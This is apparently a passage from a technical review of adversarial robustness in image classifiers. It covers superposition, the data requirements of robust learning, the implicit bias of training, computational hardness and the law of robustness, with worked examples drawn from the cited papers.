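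Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ImageNet networks, so they estimated it by training sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained networks, which suggests less superposition but does not prove it. In the last stage of a network, attacked images activated 2.8 times as many of these features as ordinary images did.

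Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task in which the true answer is always known. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network squeezes the input into m numbers before scoring k classes. If w_s and w_t are the directions that the network uses to score the correct class and the attacker's target, the most effective ℓ2 attack is proportional to

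Wᵀ(w_t − w_s),

where W is the matrix that compresses the input. The formula changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with w_t − w_s, including classes that have nothing to do with either. Attacks found by gradient search closely matched it, with a cosine of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30.

When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the true class. Superposition also affected whether attacks transferred between networks. When the evidence for different classes was independent, separately trained networks arranged their class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks into the same arrangement.

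Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer before the final scores. For each attack, they compared the changes in the scores of uninvolved classes with the changes predicted from the overlap between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. Some of the correlation at two dimensions is unavoidable because all ten scores depend on the same two numbers. The correlation at ten dimensions was also measured on successful attacks, so attacks could still fool the networks when the final layer had little interference.

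Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had an effect similar to a narrow layer's. It reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The same kind of penalty made Demontis and colleagues' linear models harder to evade, so its effect may depend on whether the model has to store many features in a shared space. However, the correlation describes the form of the attacks, not how easily they succeed.

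If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it does not. They estimated how many features a layer effectively uses from the share pᵢ of total activity that each sparse-autoencoder feature accounts for:

effective features = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four equally active features count as 4. If one accounts for 97% of the activity and the other three for 1% each, the count is about 1.2. Dividing this count by the number of units in the layer gives the degree of superposition.

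Adversarial training increased the number of effective features on two-class tasks, sometimes doubling it, but reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Small networks tended to lose features, while wide ones tended to gain them. This may explain the disagreement with Gorton and Lewis, whose toy networks had little spare capacity. The count also depends on the autoencoder's setup, so it is more reliable for comparing networks than as an absolute figure.

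### Telling the two accounts apart

Stevinson and colleagues state that their experiments show superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. The task by Tsipras and colleagues shows that it is not necessary, because a classifier that averages the weak numbers computes a single score and stores no overlapping features, yet it fails under attack. In the compressed networks, the vulnerability disappeared when the network had enough dimensions, although the rule for the correct answer stayed the same. Either cause can therefore act without the other, but how much each contributes in real networks remains open.

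The shifted-label experiment cannot settle this question. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition would produce the same result, because an attack that works through interference still activates combinations of features useful for the new class.

A more informative test would measure interference in networks trained on the images that Ilyas and colleagues filtered with a robust network. If these networks have as much interference as ordinary ones, the gain in robustness must come from the patterns removed from the data. If interference falls as well, the result would fit both accounts. Researchers would then need to reduce interference directly, without changing the training data or the accuracy on unaltered images. A large rise in robust accuracy would suggest that superposition causes the weakness, while little or no rise would suggest that the data does.

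## How do the amount and quality of training data affect robustness?

A classifier can also be fragile because its training set is too small to show where a robust boundary should go. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported that an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 withstood attacks on almost every training image but on only 47% of test images. Yang and colleagues later found the same pattern.

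### Why robustness can take more examples

Schmidt and colleagues also constructed the two-cluster task mentioned earlier, in which robust learning needs far more data than ordinary learning. One class is centred at θ and the other at −θ. Each input is a list of d numbers, made by adding bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every number in its class's centre. The vector θ has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size, and σ can be as large as a constant times the fourth root of d.

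A single example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% ordinary error. For robustness at an ℓ∞ budget of ε, up to 0.25, the number of examples that suffices is a constant times

ε² × √d.

If the number of examples is below a smaller constant times ε²√d / log d, every algorithm has an average robust accuracy practically no better than the 50% that comes from always giving the same answer.

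Suppose inputs have a million numbers, the centre's entries are all 1 or −1, and σ is 16. If a learner uses its one example as the weights of a linear classifier, each weight combines a signal of size 1 with noise of size 16. On ordinary inputs, the noise mostly cancels out over the million numbers, and accuracy is above 99.9%. An attacker prevents this cancellation by choosing the direction of each change according to the sign of its weight. The weights average about 12.8 in absolute size, so changing each number by 0.25 shifts the score by an average of 3.2 per number, while the correct class leads by only 1. Robust accuracy is practically zero. Averaging 16 examples reduces the noise to 4 and the attacker's shift to about 0.82, which raises robust accuracy above 99%.

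The proof that every algorithm fails with too few examples starts from the best estimate of θ that the training data allow. The attacker subtracts this estimate from inputs of one class and adds it to inputs of the other. Given what the learner knows, both classes then have the same distribution around zero, so it cannot tell them apart. When examples are few and noise is high, the estimate's entries are small enough for these shifts to stay within the attacker's budget. The same two shifts work against every algorithm trained on those examples, which is another reason attacks transfer.

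How much more data robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In a second task, every number is +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every number to +1 or −1 erases any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example to be both accurate and robust. Handwritten digits are similar, since most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Adding a layer that thresholds the pixels greatly reduced the number of training digits a network needed for robustness, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

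Xiong and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ding and colleagues altered the images. Smoothing the digits gradually lowered robust accuracy, and pushing CIFAR-10's pixel values towards the extremes raised it, while ordinary accuracy stayed the same.

### Room between the classes

The two clusters in the first task overlap, whereas Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, studied linear classifiers on classes with a clear gap between them. They first considered data that are only just separable, meaning that a flat boundary can stay a distance r from every input but no farther. For any algorithm trained on n examples, there are data of this kind on which its robust error at a budget of r is at least a constant times d/n, where d is the dimension. On the same data, the ordinary error of a standard method is at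 most a constant divided by n, regardless of d.

This is because many boundaries separate the classes, but only one stays a distance of r from both. To find it, the learner needs examples near the edges of the classes, and the number it needs grows with the dimension.

The need for such examples disappears if the classes are further apart. Enlarge each class by r in every direction, and suppose a flat boundary still stays at least γ from both enlarged classes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an algorithm whose robust error is at most a constant times

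(D/γ)² / n,

where D is the diameter of the enlarged classes taken together. The algorithm attacks each training example and updates the weights whenever the attack succeeds. Halving the extra margin γ quadruples the number of examples in this bound.

The bound can depend on the dimension d through D, even though d does not appear in it. Both D and γ are ℓ2 distances. Under an ℓ∞ budget, expanding a single point by r produces a cube with diagonal 2r√d, so D/γ grows with dimension unless γ grows too.

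Yang and colleagues showed that CIFAR-10's classes are further apart than twice the usual perturbation budget. But they measured distances between individual images, and the theorem assumes a flat boundary between classes with room on both sides, which does not exist for photographs. The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how many photographs a network needs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did extend the upper bound to kernel classifiers, whose boundaries can curve.

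### Extra images without labels

A robust classifier has to give the same answer for an input and for all small changes to it, and training for this consistency doesn't require labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) train an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples, use it to guess labels for the unlabelled ones, and then train robustly on both sets.

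They proved that, in the two-cluster task, this makes the few labels that suffice for ordinary accuracy enough for robustness too, if unlabelled examples make up the rest of the data. Wrong guesses cancel some of the right ones, which shortens the estimate of the centre but leaves its direction nearly unchanged, and more examples then average out the noise. Their bound has a larger constant for unlabelled examples, 288 compared with 4 for labelled ones. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar theorem, in which one labelled example and a number of unlabelled ones proportional to √d are enough.

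Carmon and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra photographs from the larger collection CIFAR-10 came from. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for a leading method without the extra images. On photographs of house numbers, replacing the guessed labels of 531,000 extra images with the true ones added at most one point, so most of the benefit came from the images.

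The same 500,000 photographs gave no robustness under ordinary training. A network trained on them this way classified 96.4% of images correctly when they were unaltered and 0% under attack. This fits the earlier finding that a classifier trained on 66 million synthetic images still had many adversarial examples.

Irrelevant data increase the number of examples needed, even with robust training. If only a share α of the unlabelled examples belongs to the task and the rest is noise, Carmon and colleagues' analysis requires 1/α times as many relevant examples. If half the data are irrelevant, that means twice as many relevant examples and four times as many examples in total. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) finds that data from another source improve robustness if they resemble the labelled data and reduce it if they are too different.

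### Generated images

A generative model can supply more training images when no suitable photographs are available. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reports that, without outside photographs, generated images raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57.14% to 66.10%. Even random inputs drawn from a bell curve fitted to the training data added almost a percentage point.

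*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang et al., 2023) varied the number of generated images while keeping the network and training length fixed. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255, in percent.

| Generated images (Wang and colleagues) | At the best point in training | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 45.3 |
| 100,000 | 58.9 | 53.4 |
| 500,000 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
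| 5 million | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| 50 million | 64.5 | 64.5 |

Without generated images, the network overfitted the 50,000 real ones and lost nine points of robust accuracy late in training. Adding half a million generated images prevented this. Increasing that number to 50 million added less than two points, partly because the network was too small and had trained too briefly to use so many images. With 20 million images, training six times as long raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%, and a larger network trained on 50 million reached 70.7%.

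The quality of generated images also affected robustness. Wang and colleagues measured quality with the FID score, which is lower when the statistics of generated images are closer to those of real ones. Training with a million generated images gave 57.8% robust accuracy when their FID score was 35.5 and 63.4% when it was 1.8. The million lower-quality images helped less than 100,000 high-quality ones did.

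Improving robustness through data quantity alone requires large increases in data. The 2024 model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* used 300 million generated images to reach 74% robust accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks that come with proofs of robustness, cites Prach and Lampert's finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raised provable robust accuracy by about 5%. Each further gain of that size requires doubling the data again.

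### Sparse regions, wrong labels and rare classes

A large dataset can still have few examples in some regions of input space. Xiong and colleagues review evidence that adversarial examples are common in these low-density regions, where a model has too little data to place its decision boundary accurately. Density is a separate property from concentration of measure. In one experiment they describe, attacks that started from images in sparse regions still succeeded after adversarial training. In another, Naseer and colleagues found that differences in density were a better predictor of which classes were fragile than differences in the number of examples.

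Wrong labels make a model less robust when the model memorises them. Each memorised mistake creates a small region of errors around a training example, and an attacker can push nearby inputs that the model classifies correctly into that region. Xiong and colleagues cite a theorem by Sanyal and colleagues that any classifier that fits random label noise in a large enough training set is likely to be vulnerable.

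A simple calculation shows why the size of the training set matters. Suppose a typical input has k training examples within the attacker's budget, and a share η of them have wrong labels that the model has memorised. The chance that at least one mistake is within reach is about

1 − exp(−ηk).

If 1% of the labels are wrong, the chance that at least one of k examples is mislabeled is 63% for k = 100 and more than 99% for k = 500. Collecting five times as much equally noisy data would therefore make the model easier to fool. Ordinary accuracy might hardly change, because the regions of error can be tiny.

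In Nakkiran's task with black and white images, the neural network became fragile by fitting wrong labels. It is less clear how much this mechanism matters for photographs. Yang and colleagues found that nearly all CIFAR-10 test images are at least seven times the usual perturbation budget away from any training image with a different label. A memorised wrong label can therefore affect robustness on these images only if the network also applies it well beyond the mislabelled image.

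Adversarial training can itself add label noise, because an attacked image keeps its original label even if the attack has changed what the image shows. According to Xiong and colleagues, Dong and colleagues found more of this noise at larger attack budgets and raised robust accuracy by filtering out doubtful images.

When one class is much rarer than another, the most accurate boundary lies closer to the rare class. Suppose each input is a single number, with an average of +1 in a class that has 90% of the examples, an average of −1 in the other class, and a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. The most accurate threshold is then about −0.27 instead of 0. Without an attack, the classifier is right on 99% of the common class and 93% of the rare one. With an attack budget of 0.5, these figures fall to 94% and 67%, widening the gap between the classes from about 7 points to about 27. Doubling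 the distance between the averages almost closes the gap. This agrees with a theorem cited by Xiong and colleagues, in which the gap depends on both imbalance and separation. They also describe experiments on image sets with many rare classes. Robustness was harder to achieve on these sets, but it improved with classifiers designed not to give rare classes smaller weights.

The frequency content of an image describes how quickly its values change from pixel to pixel. Networks can use fine, high-frequency patterns that people barely see, so an attacker can alter them unnoticed. Adversarially trained networks rely more on coarse patterns, and Chen and colleagues, whose work Xiong and colleagues review, found that this lowers accuracy on classes that need fine detail. However, coarse patterns can also be the weaker point. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured smaller margins for low-frequency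 changes than for high-frequency ones, and adversarial training mainly widened the high-frequency margins. Several papers in the survey recommend training on more varied frequencies.

### Billions of photographs

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested the models on images with random shifts in colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric mask, manipulated objects, common corruptions such as noise and blur, and changes of artistic style. They call all these tests attacks, but none searched for the worst change to an image, so the results measure resistance to unusual images, not worst-case robustness. They leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

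On these tests, the average failure rate fell by 3.16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data, but the models with more data also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the estimated reduction from ten times as much data shrank to 0.46 points, while the reduction from a model ten times larger was 12.5 points. From 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the data estimate that ignores model size implies an improvement of about 13 points, and the one that accounts for it implies only about 2. The models also differ in architecture and training method, so neither estimate isolates the effect of data.

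Comparing models of the same design is more informative. CLIP models learn from images and captions collected from the web, and among those with the same architecture, the ones trained on more data were almost always more robust. Yet most CLIP models did worse than the size of their training sets would predict, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of web data. The largest version of DINOv2, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data came close.

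## Why does training miss robust classifiers that exist?

Extra data cannot make a model robust if a robust classifier already fits the data but training produces a different one. Many settings of a network's weights usually fit the training set equally well. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to produce some of these settings rather than others.

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a case small enough to follow by hand. The training set is two points on a line, −1 in the first class and +1 in the second, and the network has two ReLU units:

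score = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂).

Every network whose score changes from negative to positive somewhere between the two points classifies both correctly. If the change happens at 0.9, an attacker can fool the network by moving the point at +1 by just over 0.1. Gradient descent does not stop at such a network, because the loss falls exponentially as the score on the correct side rises. A point with a score of 5 contributes about 150 times as much to the loss as a point with a score of 10, so each step mainly improves the score of the point closer to being misclassified. The boundary drifts towards 0, where its distance to the nearer point is largest.

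The drift is extremely slow. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that, for almost all starting weights, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks in proportion to 1/ln(t) after t steps. Halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

### Robust in weights, fragile in inputs

Implicit bias favours robustness in this tiny network, but it can do the opposite in larger ones. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, started from a known theorem about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once a ReLU network classifies its whole training set correctly, its parameters grow without limit, but their direction settles. It settles on a stationary point, meaning one that no slight adjustment improves to first order, of this problem:

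minimise the sum of the squared parameters, with every training example scoring at least 1 on the correct side.

For a linear classifier, the smallest weights that separate the training data with a fixed output margin also give the widest margin in input space, and so the most robust boundary. But a network's layers multiply one another, so the smallest parameters do not necessarily give the widest margin in input space.

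Vardi and colleagues proved that the two can conflict when the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, which limits the training set to fewer examples than dimensions. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to much larger training sets and to new inputs. They assumed the following:

- The inputs form k clusters in d dimensions. The centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and each number varies around its centre with a standard deviation of at most 1.
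- Every cluster belongs to one of two classes, and each class has a fixed share of the clusters.
- The training set has at least k × (ln d)² examples, enough to include every cluster.
- The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and gradient flow trains it with a standard loss until it fits the data.

With high probability, the trained network classifies almost all new inputs correctly. But a change of length at most a constant times √(d/k) makes it misclassify almost all of them, even though another network of the same form withstands every change of length up to √d/8.

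### One unit per cluster, or one average

In a simplified example, a 10,000-dimensional space contains 100 clusters, 50 in each class. The cluster centres are exactly perpendicular, and every input lies exactly at a centre. Each centre is 100 from the origin, so any two are about 141 apart.

Frei and colleagues' robust network has one unit for each cluster. The unit for the centre μⱼ computes

ReLU(4 μⱼ·x / d − 2),

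where μⱼ·x multiplies the matching numbers of the two vectors and adds up the results. At its own centre the unit outputs 2. At every other centre the value inside the ReLU is −2, so the unit stays off. A change of length r shifts that value by at most 4r/√d. Any change shorter than √d/2, or 50, can therefore neither switch off the right unit nor switch on a wrong one.

The alternative is a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones, divided by d. It scores +1 or −1 at every centre, so it is just as accurate. An attacker can fool it on a positive input by subtracting 1% of every positive centre and adding 1% of every negative one. Each of these 100 changes lowers the score by 0.01, so together they bring it from 1 to 0. Each has length 1, and because they are perpendicular, their combined length is only √100, or 10. In the robust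 network, the same attack lowers the active unit from 2 to 1.96 and leaves all the others off.

In general, the averaging classifier fails at a distance of √(d/k), while the network with separate units withstands perturbations of at least √d/2. The second distance is √k/2 times the first, so the two are equal with four clusters. With 400 clusters and d = 10,000, the averaging classifier fails at a distance of 5, while the network withstands at least 50.

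Averaging needs a much smaller sum of squared parameters than the robust network, which suggests why training would favour it. Two ReLU units, one for each class's average, can give every centre a score of 1 with a sum of about 0.28. The robust network needs about 200, nearly all of it for the constants that keep units off when the input belongs to another cluster. This comparison is only suggestive, since training may stop at a stationary point that is not the minimum. Frei and colleagues therefore proved that the network at every stationary point is sensitive to all k centres at once, much as the averaging classifier is.

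Their result holds for a hidden layer of any width. It also holds for any starting weights, whereas Melamed and colleagues' proof relied on leftover starting weights. The harmful change depends only on the cluster centres and the class, so it works on nearly every input and transfers between all the networks that training could reach. A nearest-neighbour classifier does not share this weakness, because fooling it takes a change proportional to √d if the clusters are tight.

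The assumptions are hard to meet at realistic sizes. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, Frei and colleagues' condition allows nine perpendicular clusters if the standard deviation is 1/√d, and fewer than two if it is 1. Experiments suggest that the effect also occurs when the proofs' assumptions don't hold. Vardi and colleagues found that the harmful change from their theorem also flipped almost all labels when the training set was much larger than the number of dimensions.

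### Changing the labels

Theorems about where training ends up may not apply well to networks whose training stops earlier, especially if convergence is as slow as in the two-point example. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analysed gradient descent over a finite number of steps. They assumed perpendicular clusters and very small starting weights, and trained only the hidden layer. They proved that every hidden unit's weights come to point towards the average of one class's cluster centres. The resulting network is almost perfectly accurate on clean inputs, but its accuracy is close to zero under attacks with a budget proportional to √(d/k).

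The proof requires the dimension to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. Ignoring constants, that means ten billion dimensions for ten clusters. In an experiment with ten clusters and only 3,072 dimensions, the units still learned averages.

Training can find a robust classifier if the labels name the cluster instead of just the class. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell all k clusters apart, then added up its probabilities for the clusters in each class. Each unit aligned with one cluster centre, and the two-class classifier withstood changes of size proportional to √d, the largest possible up to a constant factor. A unit that responds equally to two clusters no longer reduces the loss much when the network has to distinguish them.

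Finer labels alone do not guarantee this result. Li and colleagues also constructed a network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly but mixes the average of the whole class into every unit, and it is as fragile as before. Gradient descent does not arrive at that network, so its implicit bias helps here. The same bias can therefore harm or protect a model, depending on what the labels require it to separate.

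They tested this on photographs by splitting CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes, then training one deep network on the two group labels and another on the original ten. The network trained on ten labels was more robust at sorting images into the two groups. Training on all ten digit labels also improved robustness at telling odd handwritten digits from even ones. The benefit is limited, because ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are already trained on ten labels and are still easy to fool.

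It is also unclear whether complete separation is the right goal for real images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that adversarially trained networks rely more on features shared between classes at the point in training when they are most robust. Labels that give all the probability to one class may suppress these features, which softer labels preserve.

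### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two class labels and changed the activation function instead. For an input of length 1, their unit with weights w outputs

ReLU(w·x) × (cosine of the angle between w and x)^(p−1).

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU. With a larger p, the unit responds strongly only to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights.

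When the starting weights are very small, units change direction before they grow. Each cluster in the unit's class that activates it pulls it with a strength proportional to the cosine between the unit and the cluster's centre, raised to the power p − 1. Suppose the cosines for two centres are 0.6 and 0.3. With an ordinary ReLU (p = 1), both centres pull equally, so the unit turns towards their average. With p = 3, the pulls are in the ratio 0.36 to 0.09, or 4 to 1. This is greater than the 2 to 1 ratio of the cosines, so the unit turns further towards the nearer centre.

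A network with one such unit per cluster withstands changes of up to about 0.71 times the length of a centre, which is half the distance between two centres. An averaging network fails at 1/√k times the length of a centre, where k is the number of clusters. In the example with 100 clusters and centres of length 100, these distances are about 71 and 10.

In 2024, Min and Vidal proved how robust the two kinds of network are, but only conjectured that training finds them. Li and colleagues proved the conjecture for ordinary ReLU in their own setting. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) then proved that gradient flow with the modified activation finds an optimally robust classifier for perpendicular clusters, without training on any attacked inputs.

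Real data fit the theory only partly. In Min and Vidal's 2024 experiments, networks with one hidden layer sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. Larger values of p made these networks more robust and slightly more accurate. The theory would suggest that the units learn individual digits, but they did not. The gain also appeared for photographs of objects, after the researchers merged the 256 object classes into ten arbitrary groups and passed the photographs through a pretrained network. A very large p stops training, because nearly all outputs and gradients vanish.

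### Deeper networks and other optimisers

The theorem about small parameters originally required that multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer in many deep networks, break this rule. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended the theorem to a broad class of networks that includes those with residual connections, once the training loss is small enough. Researchers therefore know the optimization problem whose stationary points training approaches in these networks, but nobody has shown that those points are fragile there too.

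The optimiser determines which measure of parameter size training keeps small. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proved that gradient descent with momentum is biased towards a large margin relative to the ordinary length of the parameter vector. For Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, the margin is relative to the size of the largest parameter. For Muon, another optimiser, it is relative to a norm based on how much each weight matrix can stretch its input.

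Adam's preference is called a bias towards the ℓ∞ margin, which is easy to confuse with robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. To see the difference, suppose a linear classifier has to give the example (2, 1) a score of 1 and (−2, −1) a score of −1.

| What the weights keep small | Weights | Smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary length (gradient descent) | 0.4 and 0.2 | 1.67 |
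| Largest weight (Adam) | 0.33 and 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 0.5 and 0 | 2 |

Adam's solution is the least robust of the three to ℓ∞ attacks because it spreads weight over both numbers, so the attacker can use both. This example does not establish how the optimisers rank for deep networks. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) warns that knowing an optimiser's implicit bias is not enough to show that it generalises better than another.

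Experiments find that the choice of optimiser affects robustness. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) compares four optimisers across several datasets and architectures, and reports that Muon produced considerably more robust networks than AdamW, a variant of Adam, and was competitive with plain stochastic gradient descent. These networks were trained on attacked inputs, so the comparison does not isolate the implicit bias of ordinary training.

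Adversarial training also changes the loss so that it directly penalises sensitivity to the input. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses simplified transformers that learn a new two-cluster task from examples in their input. These transformers learn to produce optimally robust classifiers when trained with such a loss.

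### When no fast algorithm finds the robust classifier

In the cluster tasks, a robust classifier is easy to compute, and training misses it only because training is biased toward other classifiers. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in which a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples is enough to identify it, but a broad family of algorithms would need exponential time to find it.

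The statistical query model defines the family. An algorithm in this model can query the average of any function of the inputs and labels with values between 0 and 1, and it receives an answer correct to within a small error. It has no access to individual examples. Gradient descent fits the model because each gradient is an average over examples. Most other common learning methods fit it too.

In this task, such averages do not reveal the difference between the two classes. For example, suppose one class takes the values −1 and +1 with equal probability, and the other takes −√3, 0 and √3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The closest values from different classes are 0.73 apart, so each value identifies its class. But in both classes the average value is 0, the average square is 1 and the average cube is 0, just as for a standard bell curve. With more values, the classes can also match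 the bell curve's averages for higher powers.

Bubeck and colleagues used slightly blurred versions of such distributions along a few secret directions in a high-dimensional space and filled the other directions with Gaussian noise. Someone who knows the secret directions can classify the inputs robustly, but an algorithm that doesn't know them needs exponentially many queries, because nearly every query returns almost the same answer as it would for pure noise.

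They then added one more number to each input, 0 for one class and a small value ρ for the other. Ordinary learning becomes trivial because this number reveals the label. The number is an extreme non-robust feature, however, because an attacker with a budget greater than ρ can erase it. A robust learner therefore still has to search for the secret directions.

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) supports their view that data are not the main obstacle. It proves that, in the worst case over all data distributions, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. Schmidt and colleagues' clusters do not contradict this, because ordinary learning is unusually easy on them. The theorem does not limit the computing time that robust learning needs.

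Nearest-neighbour methods fall outside the statistical query model, though Bubeck and colleagues believe that the task they constructed is hard for every efficient algorithm. It is not known whether natural data pose a similar problem. Photographs are clearly easier than the constructed task. Under attack, an efficient statistical query algorithm could barely beat guessing on that task, whereas adversarial training reaches 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Computing limits might still explain part of the remaining gap.

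### When no fast algorithm finds the attack

Limited computing power can also hinder the attacker. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha et al., 2019) constructs a task in which adversarial examples exist but an attacker cannot find them in a reasonable time. The construction starts from any task with a vulnerable classifier and attaches a digital signature to every input. A signature is a short code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The new classifier checks the signature first and gives no answer if the signature is invalid.

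An attacker who alters the input must therefore forge a new signature, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. An attacker with unlimited time could try every possible signature, and the forged input would still be close to the original because signatures are short.

The classifier needs a public key to check signatures, so each input includes its own. Garg and colleagues encoded the key so that an attacker can't replace it with another valid key without altering a large share of the input. They also constructed a version in which the classifier must label every input. Its error is close to zero against attackers with limited time and about 50% against those with unlimited time.

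They also proved a converse. If such a gap exists for inputs that a computer can generate efficiently, then some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve even on average. Proving the gap without assumptions would therefore prove that P ≠ NP.

Photographs carry no signatures, and gradient search readily finds adversarial examples for ordinary image classifiers. Garg and colleagues cite a proof that attacks are also easy to find when the parts of an input are independent and the attacker can change only a limited number of them. They leave open whether computational hardness can protect practical systems, but suggest that it may explain why some defences resist attack. If so, a defence could survive testing because its adversarial examples are hard to find, even though they exist. Relying on such protection requires evidence that no faster search exists, and better searches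 have already broken defences that relied on masked gradients.

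## Do larger models resist evasion better?

A network may also miss a robust classifier because it is too small to represent one. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes far more parameters than fitting them at all. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples of d numbers each, then with high probability, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

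Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd/p).

A model generally needs about n parameters to fit n labels, but at that size its Lipschitz constant can be no smaller than √d, where d is the number of input values per example. Keeping the constant near 1 takes about nd parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so a smooth fit needs about 150 million parameters. With 15 million parameters the constant is at least about 3.2, and with 50,000 it is at least about 55.

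The law rests on three assumptions:

- The labels contain noise that nobody could predict from the inputs, and the model's average squared error on the training data is below that noise level. The model has therefore memorised some of the noise.
- A small change to the parameters changes the function only a little, and no parameter is extremely large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure: any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube satisfy it, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions.

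The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L and labels that are +1 or −1 at random. By isoperimetry, the function can often be near +1 or often be near −1, but not both. It is near the rarer value with probability at most about exp(−d/L²), so it fits all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model class with p parameters contains roughly eᵖ functions that differ noticeably, so the chance that any of them fits is at most exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L². Rearranging this condition gives the law.

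The bound is nearly the best possible. A function made of one smooth bump around each of the n training examples fits any labels, and it needs only n(d + 1) numbers, d for each bump's position and one for its height.

### A necessary condition

The law sets a minimum size for a smooth fit but does not imply that a large model will be smooth. Frei and colleagues' theorem about clustered data holds for a hidden layer of any width, so a network can have plenty of capacity and still learn a fragile classifier.

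The law also does not apply to a small model that does not fit the noise, like the linear classifier in Nakkiran's task. Bubeck and Sellke suggest using early stopping to avoid fitting it. They show that training a small network to imitate a large one improves the bound by at most a logarithmic factor in the large network's size, so the law still applies.

Taken literally, the law does not rule out a robust CIFAR-10 model with 15 million parameters. The bound of 3.2 applies to inputs rescaled so that the data have a diameter of about 1, whereas the cube of possible CIFAR-10 images has a diagonal of about 55. In ordinary pixel units, the bound is 0.058. At that value, a change at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could move the score by only about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. However, photographs do not fill the cube. They vary in fewer directions, which weakens the bound, and may lie in tighter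 clusters, which strengthens it.

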